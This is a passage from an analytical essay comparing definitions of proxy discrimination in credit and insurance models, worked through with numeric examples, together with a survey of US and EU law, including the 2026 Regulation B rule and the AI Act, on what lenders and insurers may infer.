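*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) starts from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. An analyst then labels some of the variables that the protected characteristic affects as proxies or resolving variables. A proxy is a variable that the analyst thinks should not affect the prediction. A resolving variable is one that the characteristic affects in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. The standard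 example of a resolving variable comes from admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall acceptance rate because they applied to more competitive departments. An analyst who regards the choice of department as legitimate would label it resolving.

The two labels lead to different definitions:

- A prediction shows *unresolved discrimination* if some path of arrows leads to it from the characteristic without passing through a resolving variable.
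- It shows *potential proxy discrimination* if some path leads to it from the characteristic through a proxy.
- It shows actual *proxy discrimination* if setting the proxy to different values, by intervention, would change the distribution of predictions. In symbols, P(R | do(P = p)) differs from P(R | do(P = p′)) for some pair of values, where R is the prediction and P the proxy.

The first definition suits a sceptic, who distrusts every path from race to the price unless someone has justified it. The other two suit what Kilbertus and colleagues call the benevolent viewpoint, under which every path is acceptable except those through a proxy.

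Suppose race affects income, for example through discrimination in hiring, and income affects the credit score. If the specifier labels the score a proxy, the example lender's model discriminates, because setting the flag to 1 raises the predicted default rate from 4% to 12%. If the specifier labels the score resolving, the same model does not discriminate. If the score has no label, the sceptic objects to the model but the benevolent specifier does not.

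The definition is more helpful once the specifier has chosen a label, since it can show that removing a proxy from the inputs isn't enough. Say the lender drops the score but keeps the interest rate on the applicant's existing car loan, which another lender set partly by looking at the score. If each point of score changes that rate by β, and the model gives the rate a weight of λ, then the score still moves the prediction by λβ per point. Kilbertus and colleagues would cancel this by putting the score back in with a weight of −λβ, so that the model uses

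λ × (interest rate − β × score)

Forbidding the use of the credit score would rule out this repair. Estimating β is also difficult, because an ordinary regression of the interest rate on the score won't estimate it correctly if race affects both by separate routes.

To remove unresolved discrimination, a model generally needs the protected characteristic as an input so that it can cancel the paths that bypass a resolving variable. Without it, the model can usually only drop the affected inputs, which also removes the influence accepted by whoever chose the resolving variable.

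Both approaches need a valid causal graph, as *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) also stresses, but data isn't always enough to identify one. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this for unresolved discrimination by constructing two graphs that generate exactly the same data. The most accurate predictor discriminates in one graph but not in the other, even though the same variable is labelled resolving in both.

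Tschantz objects that a useful stand-in doesn't have to be an effect of the thing it stands in for. An employer who wants to avoid high healthcare costs could ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Willingness and low costs both result from good health, and neither causes the other. Similarly, parents largely determine both a child's race and the neighbourhood where the child grows up. In a causal graph drawn that way, the neighbourhood isn't an effect of the child's race, so it couldn't be labelled a proxy if proxies had to be effects.

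### The reason an input predicts

Prince and Schwarcz's test for the life insurer also depends on the target, since an input counts as a proxy if it is useful at least partly because of its link to the protected group. Tschantz describes this as use induced by capacity. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, reads Prince and Schwarcz more narrowly, as counting an input as a proxy when it predicts the outcome *only* because of that link.

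The choice between "in part" and "only" can change whether the credit score counts as a proxy. Two versions of the example lender illustrate this. In the first, default depends on the score alone, so in both groups 12% of borrowers with the flag default and 4% of those without it do. Adding A as an input to the model changes nothing, so the score is not a proxy on either reading.

In the second version, the default rate in percentage points is

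1.6 + 6X + 6.6A

where X is the low-score flag. The blind model still predicts 12% and 4%, because two thirds of the applicants with the flag have A = 1, compared with four elevenths of those without it. When the lender adds A, the flag's weight falls from 8 points to 6. The other 2 points came from the score's link with race. The score is therefore a proxy on the "in part" reading. It isn't one on the "only" reading, since it still predicts default once the model knows A.

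The two blind models are identical, so the only way to tell the versions apart is to use repayment records broken down by race, which many lenders will find hard to get. The definitions in the previous two subsections do not use repayment records.

Comparing weights with and without A is the omitted-variable test again, which Tschantz traces back at least to a report by the US Federal Trade Commission. He notes that the result can depend on how the lender trains the model. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, tends to split a weight between inputs that carry the same information. If two inputs are equally good predictors and either would get a weight of 1 alone, each gets 0.5 when both are included. The test then makes each look like a proxy for the other, and someone has to use knowledge of the subject to decide which one is the proxy.

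### How close the link must be

Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, take capacity and use from Tschantz but define capacity much more strictly. They want to identify criteria with what European courts call an inextricable link to a protected characteristic, a category with its own legal consequences. On their reading of the cases, this link must be deterministic, not just statistical. One can often test for it by asking whether the person would have met the criterion but for the characteristic. Use means that the criterion significantly influenced the outcome and led to worse treatment.

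A criterion may count as a proxy for a protected characteristic even if the link between them holds for only part of a group. A British swimming pool once gave free entry to people of state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. Pension age counted as a proxy for sex even though only men aged 60 to 64 lost out.

Weerts and colleagues call a proxy simple if it is a single input and complex if it combines inputs, such as first name and country. A complex proxy can also meet their standard. For example, school and age together can identify someone as a man if the school once admitted only boys, because all its former pupils over a certain age are men.

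Weerts and colleagues illustrate simple capacity with the census data that Datta and colleagues used. Of the people recorded as "husband", 19,715 are men and one is a woman, because the word means a married man. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept country of birth as a proxy for race, even though all 23 people born in Laos are recorded as "Asian-Pac-Islander". There are very few cases, and there is no basis for saying that these people would have been born elsewhere if their race were different.

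The example lender clearly uses the credit score, but the score falls well short of this standard for capacity. A third of the applicants with the flag have A = 0, and 40% of those with A = 1 don't have the flag. However, the score is itself the output of a model, and one of that model's inputs might meet the standard. Weerts and colleagues note that where same-sex couples cannot marry, a credit-scoring model that uses marital status discriminates on sexual orientation. A lender that buys the score and treats it as a single input would miss this.

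| Definition | Is the credit score a proxy for race? | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Yes if ε is 0.03, no if it is 0.05 | Association and influence inside the model |
| Yeom and colleagues | Yes at 0.05, unless exempt | The same, with squared correlation |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Yes if the specifier labels it a proxy, no if resolving | The causal graph and its labels |
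| Prince and Schwarcz, "in part" | No for the first lender, yes for the second | Repayment records by race |
| Prince and Schwarcz, "only" | No for both | The same |
| Weerts and colleagues | No | Whether the link is deterministic |

### What the definitions take for granted

Some of these disagreements would remain even with perfect data. Hellman sorts accounts of proxies into three families. Statistical accounts, including Prince and Schwarcz's, rely on correlations among the input, the protected trait and the outcome. In historical accounts, whether an input is a proxy depends on whether past discrimination or injustice explains the connection. Intentional accounts require that someone chose the input in order to select people by the trait.

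Hellman tests these accounts on two cases. The first is the Facebook group, which the statistical account rightly counts as a proxy. The historical account probably does not, because people with a genetic risk would seek each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them. In the second, a bank's model uses zip codes and unintentionally turns away a disproportionate number of Black and Latino borrowers. Zip codes also predict repayment through wealth and income, so they would still predict it if the model knew race. Zip code is therefore not a proxy on Hellman's reading of Prince and Schwarcz, but it is one on the historical account. On the intentional account, neither case involves a proxy, and almost nothing in machine learning would.

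The historical account can also reverse the conclusion about the first version of the example lender, where the score predicts default equally well in both groups. Gillis observed that FICO scores count mortgage payments but not rent. If past housing discrimination helps explain why fewer minority borrowers have mortgages, and therefore why more of them have low scores, the score is a proxy on this account, however accurately it predicts default.

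Hellman doesn't think anyone can show that one of the three descriptions of a proxy is the correct one, since people use the word in all three ways. She argues that the more important question is the normative one of when a decision based on the input should face the same demand for justification as a decision based on the trait itself. The answer depends on whether discrimination requires the trait to be the decision-maker's own reason for the treatment or only a cause of it, and on why the law protects some traits and not others. Hellman thinks a cause is enough, and that race and sex deserve protection because treating people differently on those grounds is more likely to demean them. If she is right, the specifier has to consider whether sorting people by credit score is similarly demeaning, which can't be determined from correlations.

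*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that every definition of a proxy assumes something about what race is. Programmers often remove zip codes from a model while keeping other inputs that correlate with race about as well, and they seldom have to explain why. The article attributes such choices to "racial intuition" and finds the same habit among judges. In 2023, for example, Justice Clarence Thomas called "freedmen" an under-inclusive proxy for race because not all Black Americans had been slaves. This objection holds only if a proxy must match race almost perfectly. Thomas would be right under the strictest version of Datta and colleagues' definition, which requires the proxy and race to predict each other.

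The article also questions methods that purge the effects of race from a model's inputs. These methods treat race as a variable separate from its proxies, although officials have historically used ancestry, birthplace and similar facts to decide what race a person was. A lender that has no record of applicants' race has this problem when it estimates race from surnames and addresses, because its race variable then already consists of proxies. The philosopher Lily Hu, whose view Hellman discusses, holds that some of the correlations machine learning uncovers are part of what it means socially to be Black. On that view, a low score could be part of what race is, and asking whether it stands in for race would be the wrong question. Hellman replies that this may matter less in practice, since an input should be treated the same whether it is a normative proxy for the trait or part of it.

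### Choosing a definition

Tschantz doubts that any precise definition of a proxy can serve as the basis for a ban. He expects it to be either so narrow that it should be called something else or so broad that it forbids almost all classification. That seems too pessimistic for a specification that covers one model and one purpose, since whoever writes it can use different definitions for different inputs and record the reasons.

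The standard of Weerts and colleagues suits an outright prohibition, because few inputs meet it and those that do, such as "husband", essentially state the protected characteristic. But the standard is far too narrow to be the only rule, because a model can infer race fairly well from inputs with no deterministic link to it.

For the remaining inputs, Prince and Schwarcz's "in part" reading best fits the purpose of an inference boundary. It distinguishes a score that measures the risk of default from one that partly measures race, and the omitted-variable test shows how large that part is. Whoever specifies the boundary would have to set a minimum size so that trivial effects don't count, and would need outcome records broken down by group.

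Without those records, Datta and colleagues' definition is the best fallback. Applying it requires only the model's code and a sample of people whose protected characteristic is known, and it identifies which component of the model acts as the proxy. It will flag some inputs that predict for good reasons, so someone has to act as the oracle and judge which uses are justified.

The causal definitions require the most knowledge, and few specifiers could defend a complete graph of how race affects credit. Their labels are still useful. A specifier who exempts the credit score is in effect labeling it a resolving variable, and should give a reason. The proxy label is also the natural place to record the kind of historical objection Hellman describes, which the other definitions cannot capture.

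A specification has to name the population it applies to, whichever definition of a proxy it uses. Tschantz imagines an input whose correlation with a protected characteristic is strong in the United States as a whole, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. A lender that moved into Atlanta from elsewhere in Georgia could acquire a proxy without changing its model.

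## What the law lets lenders and insurers infer

A lender can choose how to define a proxy in its inference specification, but it must also obey the law, and few laws mention inference. Some laws prohibit certain reasons for treating people differently, while others prohibit certain results unless the firm can justify them. If a model learns a proxy in training, nobody had a forbidden reason for using it, so a law about reasons probably won't cover it.

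The lender whose credit score partly stood in for race is a useful test case. Its race-blind model adds 8 percentage points to the predicted probability of default for a low score, and 2 of those points come from the score's link with race. In this example, nobody at the lender wanted this or knows about it.

### Credit after the 2026 rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the main US law against discrimination in all kinds of lending. Congress passed it in 1974 to cover sex and marital status, and in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and a few other grounds. From 1977, Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency now responsible for the regulation, removed that test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final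 rule published on 22 April and in force since 21 July.

Under the old version, a lender could defend a practice with a disparate impact if the practice met a legitimate business need that less disparate means could not reasonably meet as well. An applicant suing the example lender could have started with the gap between the two groups' average predicted default rates. The lender would have answered that the score predicts default.

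The applicant could then have proposed keeping the score but cutting its weight from 8 points to 6. Predicted default rates would become 10.9% with the flag and 4.9% without it, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 2.4 points to 1.8. The lender would lose some accuracy, because the actual default rates are 12% with the flag and 4% without it. The two sides would have argued about whether the alternative served the lender's need "as well".

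Regulation B no longer allows that argument. A neutral criterion now breaks the rule only if it functions as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on a protected characteristic. The example lender's score is at least partly a proxy for race, but nobody designed or applied it with that intention. The CFPB also deleted the warning in its commentary on credit scoring systems that applicants could challenge neutral scoring factors under the effects test.

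The position is less clear once the lender finds out. Suppose an analyst runs the omitted-variable test and reports the 2 points to management, which keeps the model because it predicts well. Prince and Schwarcz would call the discrimination intentional from then on, but US courts may not. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A lender that keeps a model for its accuracy seems to be acting "in spite of" the harm.

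The CFPB left the courts to decide what evidence is enough to prove disparate treatment, declining some commenters' request to confirm that statistical imbalances alone are not. It also declined to confirm that lenders may still estimate the demographic make-up of their applicants to check their own compliance, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Lenders therefore have no assurance that testing for proxies is safe. Under ECOA they also have less reason to test than before, since a lender can hardly intend to use a proxy it hasn't discovered.

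The rule also covers proxies applied with the intention of advantaging a group. A lender might add rent payments to its data because they predict default, and find that more Black applicants qualify. The rule doesn't forbid that. But if the lender chose rent payments *because* more Black applicants would qualify, someone could argue that they are such a proxy. The specification should record why the lender chose each input, since the reason may determine whether the rule allows it.

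Attorney General Pamela Bondi took a similar approach in a July 2025 memorandum for organisations that receive federal funds. It treats neutral criteria as unlawful proxies when an organisation intentionally uses them as substitutes for race, sex or another protected characteristic. Its examples include asking job applicants to demonstrate "cultural competence" and recruiting in places chosen for their racial composition. The memorandum is guidance, and many lenders are outside its audience, but the Justice Department also enforces ECOA. In every example a person picked the criterion for a purpose, and none involves a model that found a pattern in repayment records.

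### The argument over what Congress meant

The CFPB rests its rule mainly on the wording of ECOA. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Central to its reasoning was the Act's wording about consequences, which makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA has no such phrase and only forbids creditors to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" a protected characteristic.

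Critics reply that "on the basis of" refers to effects. They point out that the Supreme Court used those words in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact, and that Congress wrote ECOA soon afterwards. The CFPB answers that the Court used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably in *Griggs*. That seems right, so the phrase is weak evidence for either side.

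Critics have a better argument in section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. It forbids discrimination "because of" race and the other listed traits and has no wording about effects. *Inclusive Communities* nevertheless held that it permits disparate-impact claims. The CFPB concedes this but points out that the Court gave only a brief explanation, citing an earlier case in which wording about effects stood right next to the disputed phrase. It adds that section 805 has an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. On the CFPB's reading, ECOA has neither such wording nor such an exemption. This is a reasonable way to distinguish the statutes, but the CFPB is largely supplying an explanation the Court didn't give, and it acknowledges in a footnote that Congress added the exemption long after it wrote section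 805.

ECOA's legislative history supports the critics. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments stated that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and it cited *Griggs* as a guide. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote Regulation B at the time, relied on this history when it adopted the effects test. The CFPB objects that the Board relied only on this history, and that a committee report can't add a form of liability missing from the statute's text. It also gives the court decisions little weight. By its count, two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and two more have assumed so without deciding. It says the first two offered little analysis, and that one of their judgments was later vacated on other grounds.

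Critics also cite a provision on punitive damages that directs courts to consider how far a creditor's violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB reads it as distinguishing degrees of intent, from purposeful conduct to reckless disregard of the law. This reading is possible but strains the ordinary meaning of the words.

The two sides also disagree about how lenders behave. The CFPB worries that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to take race into account when writing their policies, which ECOA exists to prevent and which may be unconstitutional. Opponents replied that the CFPB had given no example of a lender doing this, and that one applicant's loan, unlike a university place, doesn't deprive another applicant of one.

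The CFPB and its opponents disagree less about AI than they appear to. Many opponents told the CFPB that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB responded that neutral policies remain unlawful if they are proxies or pretexts for discrimination, and that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and hold back models that would expand access to credit. The first point doesn't answer the objection, which concerns proxies that nobody intended. But the CFPB doesn't really deny this gap, and calls the absence of liability for neutral policies with unequal effects "a choice of Congress".

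### Two lawsuits

Two advocacy groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two firms that help lenders test for discrimination, BLDS and SolasAI, brought the first challenge on 27 May 2026. In its complaint, NFHA (2026) argues that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and courts. The plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, which Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a blog by banking lawyers, describes as somewhat surprising. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027. The blog predicts that the loser will appeal and that the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB.

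On 29 October, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second case, in federal court in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced the case for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. The Center's Odette Williamson argued that credit discrimination persists "in new and disguised ways" in AI-enhanced financial products.

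Rejected applicants can also sue lenders directly and argue that the CFPB has misread the statute. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law. But ECOA protects a creditor that followed an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender whose model learned a proxy in late 2026 would probably rely on this protection, so a later decision against the rule might change little for loans the lender had already refused.

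### Mortgages and the Fair Housing Act

Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act. The CFPB cannot overturn *Inclusive Communities*, so borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over home loans. If the example lender offers mortgages, borrowers could still challenge its unintended proxy for race.

*Inclusive Communities* requires a borrower who brings a claim to identify the policy that causes the disparity, and unequal results alone aren't enough. This is feasible when the policy is a single credit-score flag, but much harder when a proxy is spread across hundreds of inputs, especially if the borrower has never seen the model.

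The Fair Housing Act also protects fewer characteristics than ECOA. It covers race, colour, religion, sex, disability, national origin and familial status, which mainly concerns households with children. It omits age and marital status, the two characteristics that Gillis recovered from mortgage files. A mortgage model that reconstructs either by accident now falls outside both statutes, unless the proxy also harms a group that the Fair Housing Act protects. ECOA even permits some direct use of age in scoring systems that are "demonstrably and statistically sound".

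Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing unintentional discrimination. An April 2025 executive order directed them to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, followed in August 2026, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has proposed repealing its disparate-impact rule under the Fair Housing Act and has cut its fair housing staff by 65%, according to the sponsor of California's AB 801, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 801 (Bonta)* (2026). Repealing the rule would remove HUD's account of how to prove a claim but not the right to bring one, which comes from the statute.

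### States that still look at results

American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict anti-discrimination rules for lenders. Massachusetts has already applied its law to a model used by Earnest, a student-loan company, and its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025. She alleged that Earnest's underwriting model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that the company had failed to test the model for such effects. Her case didn't depend on anyone at Earnest having chosen the default rate to exclude these applicants.

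New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025. It covers home lending, and state officials have said that its provisions on automated decision tools apply to lenders. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block the rule on 3 September 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). According to the association, a claimant may rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and need not show that the disparity is large or statistically significant. The lender must prove that no less discriminatory policy would have served its purpose.

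If the association describes the rule correctly, the example lender would struggle, because it would have to show that cutting the score's weight from 8 to 6 wouldn't be adequate. The association argues that lenders could protect themselves most reliably by considering race, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on these claims when Romero wrote.

California's legislature passed AB 801, the California Fair Lending Examination Act, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it (McNamara, *California fair lending, condo bills force lenders to adjust*, 2026). The state recorded it as law on 30 September 2026. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 801* (2026), a state commissioner must examine state-supervised banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders at least once every four years to check that they comply with any anti-discrimination law applicable to mortgage lending. The commissioner can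 question officers under oath, must give each lender written findings and must see that it corrects any violation. The findings are confidential but can be shared with law enforcement and other regulators.

Examination is a promising way to find proxies that nobody chose, because an examiner can inspect a model that a rejected applicant will never see. But the examiner also needs a law that such a proxy violates. In June, the California Senate Judiciary Committee noticed that the bill, at the time, required lenders to correct disparate impacts on groups listed in the Unruh Civil Rights Act, even though that state law prohibits only intentional discrimination. The bill's author agreed to refer instead to the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, under which a discriminatory effect can be unlawful. The final digest refers to "any nondiscrimination law applicable to mortgage lending", which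 is broad enough to include that Act.

Banking groups objected that the examinations would duplicate existing ones. A larger limitation for someone writing specifications is that the law covers only mortgages, so it doesn't help a Californian who is refused a credit card because of an unintended proxy.

### Insurance and the actuarial defence

US states regulate most insurance pricing, and the central idea in their laws is *unfair discrimination*. The model rating law of the NAIC, the state regulators' association, defines a price as unfairly discriminatory if, allowing for practical limitations, price differences fail to equitably reflect differences in expected losses and expenses. An insurer may therefore charge two groups different prices, and in a sense has to, if they cost different amounts to insure.

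An insurer can meet this standard while using a proxy. The insurer with the occupation flag charged flagged customers $220 more, and $120 of that came from the flag's link with the protected characteristic. An actuary who compared prices with costs would find nothing wrong, because the proxy effect is part of what makes the prices accurate. The US actuarial profession's standard on risk classification has not required proof of cause and effect, so the insurer would not have to explain why the occupation predicts claims.

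Many states forbid insurers to use race or certain other traits. These bans usually apply only to the trait itself, so a model that doesn't take the trait as an input already complies, even if it uses proxies. Some states' statutes also limit insurers to a list of approved inputs for some kinds of insurance, which controls proxies more directly.

Colorado's SB 21-169 of 2021 changed the standard for insurers' use of external consumer data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and occupation, and of models that rely on such data. Under the statute, their use is unfairly discriminatory, regardless of intent, if the data or model correlates with a protected characteristic such as race or sex, its use produces a disproportionately negative outcome for a group defined by that characteristic, and the outcome exceeds the "reasonable correlation" to the underlying insurance practice, including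 losses.

Whether the occupation flag is lawful depends on the third element. The insurer would argue that the 220 dollars equals the difference in average losses and so does not exceed a reasonable correlation. A regulator could answer that occupation itself accounts for only 100 dollars, and that the other 120 is a charge for belonging to the protected group. The statute's wording fits either comparison, so an insurer in Colorado would be wise to state in its specification which one it uses.

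Colorado's statute, New York's circular letter and the NAIC's model bulletin differ in scope and force:

| Instrument | Insurers covered | Activities covered | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 21-169 (2021) | Most personal insurance and some small commercial policies. Governance rules cover life insurers since 2023, and private car and health insurers since October 2025 | Insurance practices that use external consumer data, or models built on them | Statute, carried out by regulations for one type of insurance at a time |
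| New York Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 (2024) | Insurers authorised in New York, including health maintenance organisations | Underwriting and pricing with external data or AI | The regulator's reading of existing law |
| NAIC model bulletin on AI (2023) | Insurers licensed in a state whose regulator has issued it, about half the states by 2025 | The whole business, including marketing, claims and fraud detection | Guidance on existing law |

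Before an insurer uses external data or AI systems, New York's regulator expects it to establish that they don't discriminate unfairly or unlawfully, even unintentionally. The tests that Colorado and New York prescribe belong to the audit. The model bulletin applies more widely than either state's rules but adds less on proxies. Regulators who issue it expect insurers to have a written programme for governing AI, and remind them that the existing ban on unfair discrimination applies to decisions made by a model. The bulletin doesn't change whether that ban allows an actuarially justified proxy.

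Home insurers may also face lawsuits under the Fair Housing Act. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in federal court in Illinois in December 2022, two Black homeowners allege that State Farm's automated screening of claims subjects Black policyholders to more scrutiny and longer delays. They base this partly on a survey of about 800 policyholders. They argue that the screening tools rely on data that act as proxies for race. They don't have to show that State Farm intended the disparity.

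In September 2023, the judge dismissed two of the plaintiffs' claims but allowed a third, that State Farm discriminated in services connected with a home. The judge decided only that the allegations, if true, could amount to unlawful disparate impact, and made no finding about how the screening tools work. Still, the case shows that federal law can apply to an insurer's model without proof of intent to discriminate. It also concerns claims handling, which New York's circular letter does not cover.

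### Inferred data in the European Union

European law addresses the problem partly by restricting which data lenders and insurers may process. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The categories include genetic data, data about health or sexual orientation, and data "revealing racial or ethnic origin".

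The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these categories broadly enough to include some inferences. In *OT* (2022), a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests published in an online register, the Court held that the name of a spouse or partner was sensitive data because it could indirectly disclose a person's sexual orientation. In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), which concerned records of the websites people visit, it added that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is wrong and even if the company was not trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though the customer might have been buying for someone else.

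Under these rulings, the life insurer's record of who belongs to the BRCA Facebook group would probably count as health data in the EU. The insurer would need an exception to use the record, and it couldn't defend itself by saying nobody had looked for genetic risk. The EU rule goes further than the US credit rule, which depends on intention.

How the rulings apply to weak signals is much less clear. Minor facts that each reveal very little can together identify a person's group. Treating every such fact as sensitive would cover almost all consumer data, but treating none as sensitive would let a model combine them into a sensitive inference. The Court hasn't set a minimum probability for an inference to count as sensitive. Someone specifying a model cautiously would treat its combined estimate as sensitive data when the estimate is accurate, even if no single input is sensitive. Article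 9 also omits sex and age, so it doesn't protect against a model that infers either.

A new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, tightens the rule for consumer loans. Lenders may not use special-category data, or data from social networks, to assess whether a borrower can repay. If courts read the directive as broadly as they have read the GDPR, the ban will also cover some data that reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly.

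EU equality law also covers results. Under the directives on race and on sex, a neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the firm can show that the practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Intent is irrelevant, so the example lender would have to justify its score. If the input is inextricably linked to the trait, in the strict sense that Weerts and colleagues describe, the discrimination is direct and far harder to justify. Insurers can't avoid the problem by pricing on sex openly, because the Court ruled that out in *Test-Achats* in 2011.

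### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a duty to look for proxies. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness, set their credit scores, or assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Providers of these systems must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against them. They may process special-category data for this purpose if doing so is strictly necessary and they meet specified safeguards. Lenders and insurers must assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it.

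The EU AI Act does not define a proxy or limit how much a model may infer, so providers still have to decide which proxies to look for. Its list of high-risk uses does not include car and home insurance. It also does not include financial fraud detection, which the Act expressly excludes from the credit-scoring category, so a European counterpart of State Farm's claims screening would probably not be high-risk.

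Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until technical standards and other support were ready, or until 2 December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring and insurance pricing. A firm planning around the later date should confirm it in the consolidated text of the Act. In the meantime, the GDPR and the equality directives apply to its models.

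## Writing down which inferences are permitted

The EU's AI Act requires providers of credit-scoring and insurance systems to check their data for biases, but lets them decide which inferences to rule out. Under the new US credit rule, a lender's reasons for choosing each input matter a great deal. A firm in either place would benefit from a written record of what its model may infer about people, but neither law specifies what that record should contain.

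A full inference specification would state the model's purpose and target, and justify the target. It would list the inferences that the model may use in decisions, those that only testers may draw, and those that are forbidden altogether. It would define a proxy, set a threshold, and specify what evidence a reviewer must see and who may grant exceptions. It would also need a rule for inferences on none of these lists.

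Most of these parts come from different published proposals. Legal scholars have written about purpose and justification, and computer scientists about proxies, thresholds and testing. None of these proposals combines all the parts into one document, and the rule for unlisted inferences has no direct precedent in them.

Firms already write fairness requirements, often badly. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan system that must ensure "applicants are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". Nobody could check this, because it names no measure of fair treatment, and "financial background" might include income, job history or address. Ramadan and colleagues want a requirement to name the people it protects, the protected characteristics, the notion of fairness, and any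 data whose use is justified even if it leads to discrimination. That last item comes close to a list of permitted inferences. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026) attributes vague requirements partly to lawyers, ethicists and engineers each having only some of the relevant knowledge.

Existing documentation can supply some of the material. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, examined 20 model cards and datasheets, which are short descriptions of trained models and datasets. They found plenty of information about intended uses and limitations, but in uneven detail. When they tried rewriting it in three standard formats for requirements, only Volere, which has fields for the reason behind a requirement and the test for meeting it, captured the details engineers need to fit a model into a larger system. Each entry in an inference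 specification should probably have those two fields too.

### Purpose

The GDPR already requires firms to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) points out that this requirement is in tension with machine learning, which is meant to discover patterns that people didn't anticipate. Although a lender can't list those patterns in advance, it can state which decisions they may affect.

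Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that the GDPR's purpose-limitation rule has not worked well because firms choose their own purposes and make them very broad. A purpose like "improving our services" would rule out almost nothing, whereas "setting yearly premiums for car insurance in Ohio" would rule out using the same model to decide whose claims to investigate. Wachter and Mittelstadt also read the rule as covering only the data that go into a model.

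The purpose should also cover any model or score the firm buys. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) imagine a hospital that trains a model to detect psychiatric conditions from patients' voices. An insurer buys the model, runs it on recorded phone calls and feeds the result into its own risk model. Even if the insurer never stores or displays the estimated condition, the estimate still affects the customer's risk score. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would forbid this by limiting a model to the purposes for which its training data was collected.

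The same thing can happen inside one firm. In an example from Ramadan and colleagues, a bank lawfully uses nationality and place of birth to produce a money-laundering risk score. A second model then uses that score to set credit limits. The bank would have to state in the second model's specification whether it may receive the score at all.

### The target

Changing the target can greatly change how much the protected characteristic A would add to the prediction, and therefore the size of the proxy effect, even though an input reveals just as much about A as before.

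Suppose the insurer with the occupation flag now predicts whether customers will renew after a price rise. Customers with A = 1 renew 80% of the time and the others 50%, whatever their occupation. As before, the share with A = 1 is 0.6 higher among customers with the flag. A blind model will therefore rate flagged customers 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 percentage points more likely to renew, and all of that difference is proxy effect. This would happen even if A were unrelated to claims.

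Insurers predict what premium each customer will tolerate and adjust prices accordingly, a practice called price optimisation. Missouri barred it in 2016. The state's insurance director warned that older people were most at risk of paying more because they tend to be more loyal to their insurers, according to Insurance Journal's *Missouri Joins Other States in Barring Insurers' Use of Price Optimization* (2016). A model could learn to charge older people more in this way even if their claims were no different from those of younger customers.

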